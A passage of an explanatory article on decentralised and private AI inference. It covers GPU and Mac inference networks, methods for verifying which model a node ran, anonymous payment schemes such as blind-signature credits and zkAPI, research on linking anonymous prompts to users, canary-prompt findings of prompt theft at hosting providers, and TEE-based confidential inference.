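If a node can hold the full model, only the question and the answer need to cross the internet. In Darkbloom, a network from the company Eigen Labs, a coordinator matches each request to an idle Mac, which runs the whole model. The prices in Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* are about half the usual rate. For example, Gemma 4 26B costs $0.03 per million tokens read and $0.165 per million written. The Mac's owner keeps all of the revenue during the public trial.

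Eigen Labs says encryption and Apple's security hardware prevent both the coordinator and the Mac's owner from reading the prompt. If so, owners can switch their Macs off but cannot refuse particular prompts because of what they ask. Eigen Labs can still turn customers away, since they need a key from the company to use the service.

Chutes, from Rayon Labs, belongs to Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into subnets. Each subnet pays newly issued tokens to people who do a particular job, which on Chutes' subnet is running models on graphics chips. Customers send requests to one central address with an account key and don't choose which machine handles them. Chutes charges a price for each model, though customers can negotiate special rates. The machine's operator can read the prompt by default, according to Delphi Digital, although customers can ask for a TEE. Customers also depend on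 a company that can close their accounts.

Akash and io.net run markets, each with its own token, where customers rent whole graphics chips at prices set by supply and demand. The customer installs a model on the rented machine and decides who may use it. A customer who opens the model to the public has roughly the control that OpenAI has over ChatGPT, and can choose whether to read prompts, keep logs or refuse requests. The machine's owner can end the rental but normally has no reason to look at individual requests, though they could look for them unless the machine has a trusted execution environment (TEE).

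### Paying for a large model and getting a small one

A node paid to run a large model can keep more of the money by running a smaller one, or by rounding the weights more heavily than it promised. The user gets a fluent answer either way and probably won't notice. Someone therefore has to check the work, and the main methods differ enormously in cost. The table draws on Delphi Digital and *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

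| Method | How it works | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated computation | Several nodes answer the same request and compare results | A full run for each extra node | Different chips round numbers differently, so honest answers may not match exactly |
| Random audits with a stake | Checkers re-run some answers, and cheats lose a deposit | Small if audits are rare | Checkers may not bother to check |
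| Statistical fingerprints | Checkers compare a sample of the model's internal numbers or word probabilities | Under 0.1% in one design | They catch most cheating, with no guarantee |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The node proves mathematically that it ran the model | Roughly 10,000 times the normal work | Far too slow for large models |

Delphi Digital estimates that generating a zero-knowledge proof for Llama 3 takes about 150 seconds per token. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take twelve and a half hours to prove. Repeating the computation is more practical if engineers make every machine produce byte-for-byte identical results, which adds less than 2% overhead to a run. Checkers can then settle a dispute by re-running the model and comparing the results.

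Random audits can deter cheating at low cost if the penalty is high enough, because the network then needs to check only a few answers. Suppose a node saves $0.01 by using a smaller model for one answer, and the network audits 1% of answers. The node's average gain from cheating is 0.99 × $0.01, or $0.0099, and its average loss is 0.01 × the penalty. Cheating therefore loses money on average once the penalty exceeds $0.99. If the network audited only one answer in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed $9.99.

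The stake also has to cover all the penalties a node might incur before anyone collects them. A node that cheats on 10,000 answers can expect about 100 penalties, but if its stake is only $10, it would lose only that amount and still make a profit of roughly $89, unless the network expelled it first.

Audits also face the verifier's dilemma. If most nodes are honest, a checker who always reports "correct" without checking anything will usually be right.

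### How VeriLLM checks an answer

VeriLLM is designed to reduce the computation audits need and to catch checkers that skip the work. Several of its authors work at Gradient, the company behind Parallax. It assumes that the model is split into slices and that several nodes hold each slice. A scheduler randomly chooses one node in each group to do the work and others to check it, and anyone can verify afterwards that the draw was fair. The working nodes record their activations and publish a signed cryptographic fingerprint of them, so they can't change the record later.

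Once the answer is complete, the checkers run the question and answer through their own layers. Because the text already exists, they can process it in one parallel pass instead of token by token, as in speculative decoding. Each checker must publish a fingerprint of its results before a second random draw decides which numbers it must reveal. A checker that did no work will almost certainly have the wrong numbers and lose part of its stake. Checkers also seal their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, so they can't copy each other.

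The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between machines. When an Apple M4 and an Nvidia 5090 ran the same model, 1,240 of 3,584 numbers matched exactly and nearly all the others were very close. When one of the machines used a compressed version of the model, only 29 matched exactly and most of the others were much further apart. VeriLLM accepts the first pattern of differences and rejects the second.

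If most checkers reject an answer, the node that produced it can appeal once to a larger group. In the paper's example payment scheme, a node earns 6 units for an accepted answer and loses 2 for a rejected one, but loses 10 if it appeals and fails. Appealing is therefore worthwhile only if the node has more than a 50% chance of winning. Honest nodes should have a better chance than that, and dishonest ones a worse chance, as long as most checkers across the network are honest.

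Wang and colleagues tested the system with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten machines. It caught more than 99.8% of answers forged with a smaller model, more than 99.9% of compressed models and lazy checkers, and every answer that a node had cut short. Detection took 1.2 to 2.8 seconds on average. The system also wrongly rejected 1.9% of honest results. Appeals would probably overturn many of these rejections, but the paper's example of a tolerable rate is 0.1%.

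According to the abstract, the overhead of checking is about 1% of inference, but the paper's breakdown of a typical request puts it at 3.5% of the total time. Elapsed time also understates the computing involved, because the checkers run in parallel. The working nodes took 1,278 milliseconds and the re-run took 33, so three checkers would add nearly 8% to the machine time.

Blockchain fees look like a bigger obstacle, even though they are only $0.003 to $0.004 per check. The test request had a 512-token question and a 128-token answer, which would cost less than $0.00004 at Darkbloom's price for Gemma 4 26B. Recording a check for every such request would cost nearly 90 times as much as the request, and checking just 1% of them would almost double the price. The fees would be smaller relative to the price of requests with longer answers, and the authors suggest handling many checks together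 in future.

VeriLLM does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, and both models on Darkbloom's price list are of this type. The ten test machines shared a fast local network, so the results are weak evidence about delays over the internet. Checking also exposes the question to more people, because everyone who checks the first slice receives the full text.

### The right model for the wrong purpose

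These methods can show which model ran, but not whether the use was acceptable. A node that runs the promised model to write phishing emails will pass. Dolphin, a network built around "uncensored" models, samples the weights loaded in a node's memory and compares them with the approved model, so a successful check can confirm that the node is running the uncensored version. Delphi Digital puts the overhead at about 0.1%.

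Checking could penalise an operator for adding a safety filter. If a VeriLLM node operator added a filter that replaced dangerous answers with refusals, the text would no longer match what the model would have written. The checkers would reject it, and the operator could lose part of their stake.

Deposits can also back judgements about content, though these are harder to get right. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of human and automated auditors who stake money on whether a model's reasoning is sound. The network reached 72.4% accuracy, well below VeriLLM's rate for spotting the wrong model. Even perfect accuracy would not show whether a use is acceptable, because sound reasoning can also serve fraud.

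### How many people use these networks?

Chutes has the best public record, and its figures show why token counts need careful reading. *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, published by TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor, puts its peak at roughly 160 billion tokens in a day. The blog Own Your Mind compared this claim with public counts from OpenRouter, a large gateway that sells access to many providers' models. Chutes' traffic on OpenRouter peaked at about 42 billion tokens a day in February 2026 and later fell to about 6.8 billion. These counts don't disprove the claim, because they leave out customers who go to Chutes directly.

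But much of the traffic did not cover its costs. Chutes' *From Volume to Value* lists about 40 billion tokens a day that the company has since dropped. Half came from a sponsored free tier, a quarter from free quotas for some 11,000 users, and a quarter from a private model that cost nine times what it earned. Hardware was also cheap at the time, because Bittensor's token payments brought in top data-centre chips for about $0.77 an hour. TAO Daily says that market has largely disappeared.

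Chutes earns money from at least part of its traffic. TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS* reports the team's claim of more than $1.3 million in revenue over 90 days, and Chutes (2026) announced a record $340,000 per trillion tokens in July, or 34 cents per million.

The volumes are still small compared with the wider market. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts OpenRouter's total at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Chutes' best day would be about 0.6% of that, and 6.8 billion tokens would be less than 0.03%.

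Other networks look smaller, or publish figures that are hard to interpret. Delphi Digital, whose author owns tokens in some of the projects covered, reports that Darkbloom had about 250 Macs online at its peak and had served a little over 600 million tokens in total by around June. At the current price for text written by Gemma 4 26B, that many tokens would bring in $99. Eigen Labs offers owners $10 to $40 a month for keeping an eligible Mac online, so 250 of them would cost at least $2,500 a month. At this stage, the network probably relies more on subsidy than on revenue from customers.

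Dolphin claims a sustained speed of 9,400 tokens per second and a total of 3.2 billion tokens. It would have produced that total in four days at that speed, so the claimed speed is probably closer to capacity than to typical use. Inference.net, which also checks models with statistical fingerprints, reports between 5,000 and 10,000 graphics chips, depending on the source. Akash and io.net have rented out machines for years, and Delphi Digital considers rental the only part of the sector with a working market, but it doesn't say how much of the rented capacity runs language models.

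### The parts that stay central

Most of these networks rely on a company or machine in the middle. A gateway can cut off nodes it doesn't own. For example, according to Miller, OpenRouter disconnected three providers in November 2026 after a researcher's test for leaked prompts. The providers could keep running their machines, but they lost the customers who came through OpenRouter.

Coordinators are another centralised part of these networks. Darkbloom needs one to match requests to Macs. Shard's coordinator runs the small guessing model, so it has to handle the text, and someone could in principle put a content filter there. leyten rules out such a filter on principle. VeriLLM describes its scheduler as "logically centralized". Public random draws make it easy to catch a scheduler that favours certain nodes, but they don't help users if the scheduler stops working.

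The founding companies also keep much of the control. When Chutes reviewed its finances, it found three or four companies routing heavy traffic through $20-a-month subscriptions, with up to $6,400 of use on a single account, and stopped it. Chutes did this to save money, but a company that can trace usage to an account and block it could also block an account it suspected of fraud.

Some newer projects are trying to remove intermediaries. AntSeed lets buyers and sellers of inference connect directly, with no company server between them, but some of its sellers pass requests on to ordinary providers, which can still refuse them. MeshLLM, built by people connected to Jack Dorsey's payments company Block, goes further. It has no token or gatekeeper, and its nodes find one another without a central server, so a user refused by one node could ask another.

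## How can someone pay for inference without being identified?

Most of the services described so far charge users, and the payment can identify a user even if nobody reads the prompts. Suppose the person with the lump in the neck pays for an answer in cryptocurrency. They would probably buy USDC on an exchange, which has to check their identity, then withdraw it to a wallet address and pay the seller from there. The exchange knows which customer withdrew coins to that address, and the public blockchain shows where the coins went next. Moving the coins to a fresh address first does little to hide the connection, because that transfer is public too.

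A card payment is more private than a stablecoin transfer in one respect, because only the bank, the card company and the seller see it, while anyone can see the transfer. The transfer doesn't show the payer's name, but a court order to the payer's exchange, or a data breach there, could reveal it.

### A stablecoin payment for each request

The simplest way to pay with a stablecoin requires no account, but the payment can still be traced. This method uses x402, a payment standard from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required". A program asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The program then signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. Nobody has to register or enter a card number, which also suits software agents that buy things on their own.

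In their February 2026 proposal, Crapis and Buterin object that a blockchain transaction for every request is slow and expensive, and that the pattern of payments is hard to hide. A developer in the thread below the proposal had cut the number of transactions by having the customer pay once and then sign each later request with the same wallet. This took a day and 290 lines of code, and the server can check a signature in microseconds. However, the server recognises the wallet every time, so the wallet is effectively a pseudonymous account. The developer considered this acceptable because the customers wanted the service to remember their sessions.

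Another participant suggested a payment channel, which is a running tab between one customer and one seller that they settle on the blockchain at the end. If the customer deposited the money anonymously, the payment would not reveal their name. But the seller would still know that all the requests came from one person, so a single careless prompt could identify the customer behind all of them. Staying anonymous therefore also requires preventing the seller from linking requests to each other.

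### Signing a token without seeing it

A seller can check that a request has been paid for without learning which customer sent it, if the seller signs prepaid tokens without seeing them. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* explains this with an analogy to voting. A voter lays carbon paper over a ballot and seals both in an envelope. An official checks who the voter is and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the ballot. When the votes are counted, anyone can see that the signature is genuine, but the official can't tell whose ballot it is.

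The cryptographer David Chaum invented the digital version, called a blind signature, in the early 1980s. For an example with small numbers, suppose the seller publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. The result of each calculation is the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The customer picks a token, 17, and a blinding number, 2. They calculate 17 × 2³ = 136, which leaves a remainder of 4, and send the 4 to the seller.
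2. The seller takes payment and signs the 4 by raising it to its secret power. 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves 16.
3. The customer divides 16 by the blinding number and gets 8, which is a valid signature on 17.
4. Later, the customer spends the token by sending 17 and 8. The seller checks that 8³, or 512, leaves 17.

When it sold the token, the seller saw only 4 and 16. It can't link these to 17 and 8, because a different blinding number would have turned a different token into the same 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret number.

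The seller keeps a list of spent tokens so that nobody can use one twice. Chainbound recommends making tokens expire after a fixed period, which lets the seller clear the list. The computing time is negligible, as signing 30 tokens takes about 1.2 milliseconds.

Companies already use this kind of system. Cloudflare, which protects websites from automated traffic, adopted the Privacy Pass protocol in 2017 so that people who solved one puzzle to show they were human would face fewer puzzles on other sites. Kagi, a subscription search engine, uses Privacy Pass so that paying customers can search without their searches being linked to their accounts. For language models, *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (2024) proposes partially blind signatures, which leave an agreed part of the token, such as an expiry date, readable.

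None of this requires a blockchain. A seller could take a card, check a passport and keep full billing records without knowing which customer sent which prompt. This weakens the objection, raised in the thread, that know-your-customer rules would stop OpenAI from selling private credits, because OpenAI could identify every customer and still sell them tokens it can't trace. But it could no longer compare requests from the same customer, which is how it detects some kinds of misuse.

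A payment token has a fixed value, but the cost of a language model's answer depends on its length, which nobody knows in advance. Chainbound leaves this pricing problem open for language models.

### Credits that allow for refunds

Crapis and Buterin's answer is to charge the highest possible price first and give back the difference, without learning who receives it. Their system works as follows:

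1. The user's software invents a secret number, k, and computes its hash, a scrambled fingerprint that nobody can turn back into k. The user pays a deposit, D, into a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract adds the hash to a public list of depositors.
2. Each request uses a numbered ticket. The ticket index, i, starts at 0 and rises by one each time.
3. The user's software attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the sender is somewhere on the list and has enough money left. The proof doesn't reveal which depositor it is, or the ticket index.
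4. The software also attaches a nullifier, a one-time tag computed from k and i. The server checks that it hasn't already seen this tag.
5. The server runs the model and works out the true cost. It then signs a refund for the difference between this and the maximum price, Cmax. The user keeps the refund and counts it in later proofs.

The user has enough money for a new ticket if (i + 1) × Cmax ≤ D + R, where D is the deposit and R is the total of all refunds so far. The left side is what the user would have spent if every ticket, including the new one, had cost the maximum.

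Suppose a user deposits $100, and each call has a maximum price of $1 but actually costs 20 cents. The user gets an 80-cent refund for each call and waits for it before sending the next request.

| Ticket index | Spending at the maximum price | Deposit plus refunds | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $100.00 | Yes |
| 99 | $100 | $179.20 | Yes |
| 495 | $496 | $496.00 | Yes, exactly |
| 496 | $497 | $496.80 | No |

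Because the count starts at 0, ticket 495 is the 496th call. By then the user has spent $99.20, and the remaining 80 cents can't cover the maximum price of another call. Without refunds, the user would have had to stop after 100 calls and only $20 worth of computing.

The deposit alone covers the first 100 tickets, so the user's software could send 100 requests at once without waiting for refunds.

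A high maximum price ties up more money. One of the proposal's authors wrote in the thread that the gateway OpenRouter requires a budget of more than $5 for a request to a leading model, although the average request costs about a cent. With a $10 deposit, a $5 maximum and an actual cost of one cent per call, the rule allows 501 calls and leaves $4.99 unspent. Without refunds, the same deposit would cover only two calls.

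The most detailed criticism came from omarespejel, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, who wanted to drop refunds. Users would choose one of a few fixed answer lengths, such as 256 or 2,048 tokens, and pay a flat price for it. All requests of one size would then look the same on the bill. Dropping refunds would also stop servers from cheating customers by refunding too little, which anonymous customers can't dispute without revealing who they are. By omarespejel's estimate, unused length would add 20 to 40 percent to the cost.

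The source with the OpenRouter figures put the extra cost closer to a hundredfold. The same system handles requests to translate two words and to prove a theorem, and the proof might take 100 tokens of reasoning or 100,000. Flat prices could still work for short chats, where users can roughly predict the length of the answer, but they look much less suitable for research or programming.

A later version of the proposal had a more serious flaw, which omarespejel also found. To save users from storing a growing number of refunds, the authors let the server keep a running total in encrypted form, which it could add to without reading. The zero-knowledge proofs worked as intended, but the same message also contained the encrypted total exactly as the server had last signed it, so the server could recognise the user from one request to the next. omarespejel wrote a short simulation that recovered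 each user's full chain of requests from the server's records alone. Crapis then added a step that changes the appearance of the encrypted total before each use.

### Catching someone who spends a ticket twice

A dishonest user could use one ticket for two different requests. The server would receive the same nullifier twice and could refuse the second request, but under the proposal, reusing the ticket also exposes the user's secret number.

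With each request, the user's software must send a point (x, y) on the line y = k + a·x. The intercept, k, is a secret number. The slope, a, is a hash of k and the ticket index, so it differs for each ticket. The x value is a hash of the message.

Let k be 7 and a be 3. If the first message has x = 2, then y = 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. This one point doesn't reveal k, because a line through it could cross the y-axis anywhere. If the user then sends a different message with the same ticket, and it has x = 5, then y = 7 + 3 × 5 = 22. The server now has two points on the same line, so it can calculate the slope as (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and then k as 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who has k can claim the deposit.

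An honest user sends one point per ticket. Points from different tickets lie on lines with different slopes, so they can't be combined in this way. Sending the same message again after a lost connection is also safe, because it produces the same point. Users can't cheat by sending a false y, because the zero-knowledge proof also covers the calculation of y.

The technique, called a rate-limit nullifier, was designed to limit spam, and several people in the thread doubted that it suits payments. One pointed out that a seller paid per request has little reason to limit requests. Others described how a user could cheat a seller that collects its money after every ten requests. The user could make nine requests, deliberately expose their own secret by spending a ticket twice, and use that secret to take back the deposit before the seller collects. At 20 cents a request, the seller would lose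 $1.80. It could collect more often, but would then pay more in blockchain fees. One participant suggested temporarily freezing a forfeited deposit so the seller has time to claim its share.

The trap catches only people who cheat on payment. Crapis and Buterin propose a separate deposit, the policy stake, to deal with users who pay honestly but break the usage policy.

### The system that launched in October

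Meanwhile, the Open Anonymity Project was running a simpler service, a chat program called OA Chat that gives users anonymous tickets for commercial models. Its creators, Liu at Stanford and Chi at the University of Michigan, said on Brave's podcast in May that the university was paying for the inference and that they might eventually have to charge. Liu insisted that the layer between user and model must not have access to the user's identity or prompts, because otherwise it would become another place where everyone's conversations accumulate.

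The project then worked with the Ethereum Foundation on a system that adds payment, which they launched as zkAPI on Ethereum's main network on 1 October 2026. *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026) describes how it works. A user deposits ETH, Ethereum's own currency, or a token such as USDC into a vault contract, which records the balance as a private note. The user's software sends the zkAPI server a zero-knowledge proof that a funded note backs the request, without revealing which one. The server replies with a temporary API key that has a spending cap, and the user sends prompts straight to the model provider with this key. When the key expires, the server deducts what the user spent from the private balance. The design again uses a nullifier.

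The biggest change from the February proposal is that a proof now gets the user a temporary key that can cover many requests. The proposal required a proof for each request, so this saves a lot of work. A developer who built a demonstration of the proposal left out the rate limits and the slashing because they would have made the proofs slower. The drawback of a temporary key is that the provider can presumably link all the requests made with it. If the person with the lump in the neck used the same key to ask about the lump and about a dispute with a named employer, the provider could link the two questions.

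Using a new key for each conversation would avoid most of this. Keeping the same key within a conversation would give up little privacy, because a chatbot needs the earlier messages to answer the later ones and, as Chainbound notes, the provider can therefore link them anyway.

The other big change in zkAPI is that one party checks the payment and another reads the prompts, whereas in the proposal a single server does both. The model provider receives only an ordinary key, so it doesn't have to deal with deposits or proofs. Someone still has to hold the account that the keys draw on, presumably whoever runs the zkAPI server, and the provider could close that account.

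| Method | What could identify the payer? | Which requests can the provider link? | How does it handle an unknown price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and account | The name on the card | All of them | Bills for actual use |
| Stablecoin payments with x402 | The wallet address | All from the same wallet | Sets a price or tier in advance |
| Blind-signature tokens | The purchase, but not the use | Messages in one conversation | An open problem |
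| Crapis and Buterin's credits | The public deposit, but not the use | Messages in one conversation | Refunds part of a maximum price |
| zkAPI | The public deposit, but not the use | Everything sent with one key | Deducts actual use when the key expires |

The last two columns assume that the provider looks only at the payment. In practice, the provider also receives the prompt, the internet address it came from and the time it arrived.

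No usage figures for zkAPI have emerged so far. The number of users matters for privacy, because a payer who proves only that they are one of the depositors has little anonymity if there are just twelve. Anyone can count the deposits in a public contract, but one person can make several, so the count may overstate the number of depositors. Chainbound sees the same danger for blind-signature tokens if a company sells them as a separate plan that few customers choose. The danger would disappear if the company made private tokens the default.

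### What still gives the user away

The first weak point is the deposit, which is an ordinary public transaction. The exchange that sold the coins can tell that its customer has paid for private AI before they send a single request. A participant in the thread under Crapis and Buterin's proposal added that people tend to buy AI credits when they need them. If someone deposits $100 and an unknown user starts sending requests a few minutes later, while few other people are using the service, it is easy to guess that they are the same person.

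The same participant suggested hiding the amount and the depositor's identity, starting at the deposit. They also suggested letting users voluntarily prove that their funds comply with the rules, which would address some concerns about money laundering. Waiting before using new credits would also help, and Chainbound recommends that the software do this automatically.

Another drawback of USDC, for anyone hoping to avoid central control, is that its issuer can freeze coins at any address. The issuer has done so with contracts connected to privacy services, and could presumably freeze the USDC in a vault too. ETH has no issuer with this power, but its price fluctuates.

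A user's internet address can also identify them. zkAPI users send their prompts straight to the provider, so it sees their address unless they hide it some other way. Commercial services such as Venice and PayPerQ (PPQ) pass prompts on for their customers, so the provider sees the service's address instead. But the service can read the prompts, and customers have to trust that it doesn't keep them. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard that Chainbound recommends, avoids both problems with a relay that sees the sender's address but can't read the message. This protection fails if the relay and the provider share their information.

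A mix network is harder to defeat because it sends each message through several relays and adds dummy traffic to confuse observers. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes a system that runs models behind such a network, so that no single server can connect a question with its answer. Mix networks generally gain this protection by delaying messages, which is more of a problem for live chat than for a task that runs overnight.

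Even with the address hidden, the requests themselves leave traces. omarespejel listed several things a server can measure, including the length of each answer and the time until the first word appears, and argued that software could use them to group one user's requests. An old weakness in vLLM, a popular program for running models, let an observer tell from reply times whether a request began like an earlier one. The program reused its work on text it had already processed, so these requests got faster replies, and a shared opening of only eight tokens was enough to detect almost every time. The developers fixed this leak, but omarespejel expects similar ones wherever a server reuses work in this way.

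One of the authors answered that the proposal already assumes a worse case, in which the service that takes the payment forwards prompts to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic that users can't trust at all. Users would therefore also need a mix network and the kind of local prompt-cleaning model that Buterin recommends. The author conceded that even this would be "far from perfect". But if content and timing let someone link 80% of a user's requests, the other 20% would stay anonymous, whereas with an ordinary account a single identifying prompt can expose everything.

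The strength of this argument depends on how well a provider can link a conversation to a user from its text. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on real conversations. They imagined that users had switched from ordinary accounts to an anonymous service. The provider has the old conversations with names attached and tries to match the new ones to them. The attack compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and picks the closest match.

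Among users who had a history with the provider, the attack correctly identified at least one anonymous conversation for about 50 to 75 percent of developers using coding assistants and at most about 10 percent of general chatbot users. Random guessing reached at most 5 percent for the developers and 1 percent for the chatbot users. In both cases the researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly named no more than 10 percent of the users who had no history. The coding result is uncertain because only about 30 developers in the test had a history to match.

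A provider would also get many false matches. Suppose an anonymous service has 1,000 users with old ChatGPT accounts and 10,000 without. At the chatbot rates, OpenAI would correctly identify about 100 people and wrongly name about 1,000. If nearly all the users had old accounts, most of the names could be right. A match is enough to start an investigation or choose an advertisement, but it would be poor evidence in court.

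The test also counted a user as identified if the attack matched only one of their conversations, so the rest may have stayed anonymous, as the author supposes in the reply. The researchers therefore tried grouping anonymous conversations by who wrote them, without using names. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their best methods scored about 0.6 for the coding conversations and 0.5 for the general ones, while crude methods scored between 0.1 and 0.3. So a provider could rebuild parts of many people's histories, though with plenty of mistakes.

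Pham and colleagues tested the Open Anonymity Project's scrubber, which rewrites prompts to replace names with placeholders and smooth out emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. It made almost no difference to how many users the attack identified. This is probably because embeddings mostly reflect a conversation's subject, and a developer who keeps working on the same unusual program has the same subject every day. Older histories were less useful to the attacker, so someone who gave up their account long ago would be harder to match.

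Liu makes a similar distinction. Asking where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto is sensitive mainly if the provider knows who is asking, and many people might ask the same thing, so unlinkable payment works well for such questions. But someone who uploads a CV and then talks for an hour about their mental health has identified themselves in the text. For such conversations, Liu proposes a "secretary", an open-weight model on the user's own device or in protected hardware. It would have all the user's information, answer most personal questions itself, and send a remote model only what each task requires.

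## Can the operator of the machine be kept from reading the prompts?

Anonymous payment hides who sent a prompt, but whoever runs the model can still read it. The usual protection is a promise from the provider, often of zero data retention (ZDR), which means that the provider doesn't routinely store a prompt or its answer after handling the request. Customers normally can't tell whether a provider keeps this promise, but in 2026 a security company found an indirect way to test it.

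### Prompts with bait in them

Between July and November, HD Moore and colleagues at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and hid unique fake secrets in each one. Moore published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). The secrets included web links and access keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that anyone who tried a key must have got it from the only prompt that contained it, so the team could look up where it had sent that prompt and with which privacy setting.

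The team found thieves taking data from three companies that host models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. The companies were also handling real customers' requests, so the thieves almost certainly copied those along with the bait.

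In the largest breach, someone took every test request that one provider received during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, which suggests the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. If so, a ZDR setting could not have helped, because the copying would have happened before the provider applied it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR flag.

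Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest seller, sellers offered very low prices and logged what customers sent. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into login screens by hand. A gateway had been quietly passing some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace, though its operator told Dragos that the practice has stopped. The team also traced about 2,000 request routes, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify.

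A Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", and even for prompts sent through American companies that resell its models. Software can open a link without anyone reading the prompt, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has described a system that does this. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary from anoni.net, MiniMax said on 24 November that its security software had collected links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, and automatically visited some of those links. MiniMax has switched off the system on the routes where it confirmed the problem, and said it found no sign that anything else in the prompts had reached outsiders.

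But automatic scanning doesn't explain everything. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link from that prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy.

The study can't show how common leaks are. It found three breached providers, but there may have been more, because it would not have detected a thief who read the prompts without taking the bait. The findings are still strong evidence that a zero data retention (ZDR) setting protects a prompt only as well as the least secure company that handles it.

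OpenRouter, the large gateway, acted within three days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers, notified potentially affected customers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Dragos had flagged some of the 125, and OpenRouter withdrew the rest as a precaution. OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests regularly and to check whether providers forward requests to others. It did not name the providers it removed, and neither company has said whether they are the three breached providers that Dragos found.

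*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists three providers that have admitted incidents. At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token, which let outsiders download stored samples of prompts. At Novita, faulty routing sent more requests than intended to MiniMax's own service. The third provider, Phala, sells only inference that runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), so neither its staff nor a thief should have been able to read the prompts.

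### How a prompt stays encrypted

Ideally, the operator would run the model on encrypted text and never decrypt it. This is possible in principle. Suppose a user's public numbers are 33 and 3, the secret number is 7, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The user encrypts 2 and 3 by cubing them, which gives 8 and 27. A server multiplies these to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. The user decrypts 18 by raising it to the seventh power, which gives 6, the product of 2 and 3, although the server received only 8 and 27.

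Running a language model also requires addition, and billions of operations for every token. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication, but it turns each number into a much larger encrypted object and must repeatedly remove errors that build up during the calculation. According to Biderman and colleagues, existing techniques of this general kind either make the answers worse or run several orders of magnitude slower. Even with a thousandfold slowdown, a model that normally writes 50 tokens per second would take 100 minutes to write a 300-token answer.

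Confidential inference avoids this cost by decrypting the prompt, but only inside a TEE. If the person with the lump in the neck used such a service, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

1. The user's software asks the remote machine for an attestation. This is a certificate that the chip signs with a key the manufacturer built into it. It contains a fingerprint of the program running in the protected part of the machine.
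2. The software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the program's source code. If they differ, it sends nothing.
3. The software and the protected program agree on a new secret key for this conversation, and the software encrypts the question with it.
4. Inside the TEE, a small program called a proxy decrypts the question and passes it to the model.
5. The protected program encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE, and the user's software decrypts it.

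The operator can measure the size and timing of the messages but can't read them. Step 2 has to be tied to step 3, because otherwise an impostor could show a genuine machine's certificate and then offer its own key.

Large models run on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover these as well as the main processor. Biderman and colleagues built a prototype with a protected AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, which encrypt everything that passes between them. Checking the two chips' attestations added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. After that, the slowdown depended on the size of the model. With 4 to 16 requests running together, a 3-billion-parameter model slowed by about 28.5% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.6%. Averaged over all the loads tested, a 32-billion-parameter model slowed by 0.3%.

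Encryption slows the transfer of data between the chips. It slows larger models proportionally less because they spend more time computing for each transfer. The overhead rose significantly when the machine handled 32 or more requests at once. The researchers consider that unusual for live chat, but a busy commercial service might well run that many. Even so, the overhead is tiny compared with that of homomorphic encryption, and is probably no longer a serious obstacle for large models.

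### What the user has to trust instead

Biderman and colleagues say that their design requires trusting Nvidia and AMD, as well as the user's own computer. If a chip maker's signing keys leaked, whoever obtained them could produce valid certificates for any program. The prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which used closed-source code beneath the researchers' program, so its users had to trust Microsoft too.

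Users also have to trust the published code. A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but someone has to read the program to find out whether it is safe. Miller, who reviews such systems, knows of only one professional audit in this area, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack. Phala and NEAR AI depend on this software, and the reseller Venice depends on it through them. Volunteers do most of the other reviewing. Miller knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in this software.

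Safe code can still have unsafe settings, such as a missing password or a test mode left on. Gateways are another weak point, because a reseller may pass on a prompt it can't decrypt but still handles anything sent outside the encryption.

Most users will never check any of this themselves. Public logs partly make up for that by keeping old certificates and a record of code changes, so an auditor can later work out what was running on a particular day. This can expose a dishonest operator, but only after the machine has processed the prompts.

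### How protected prompts got out

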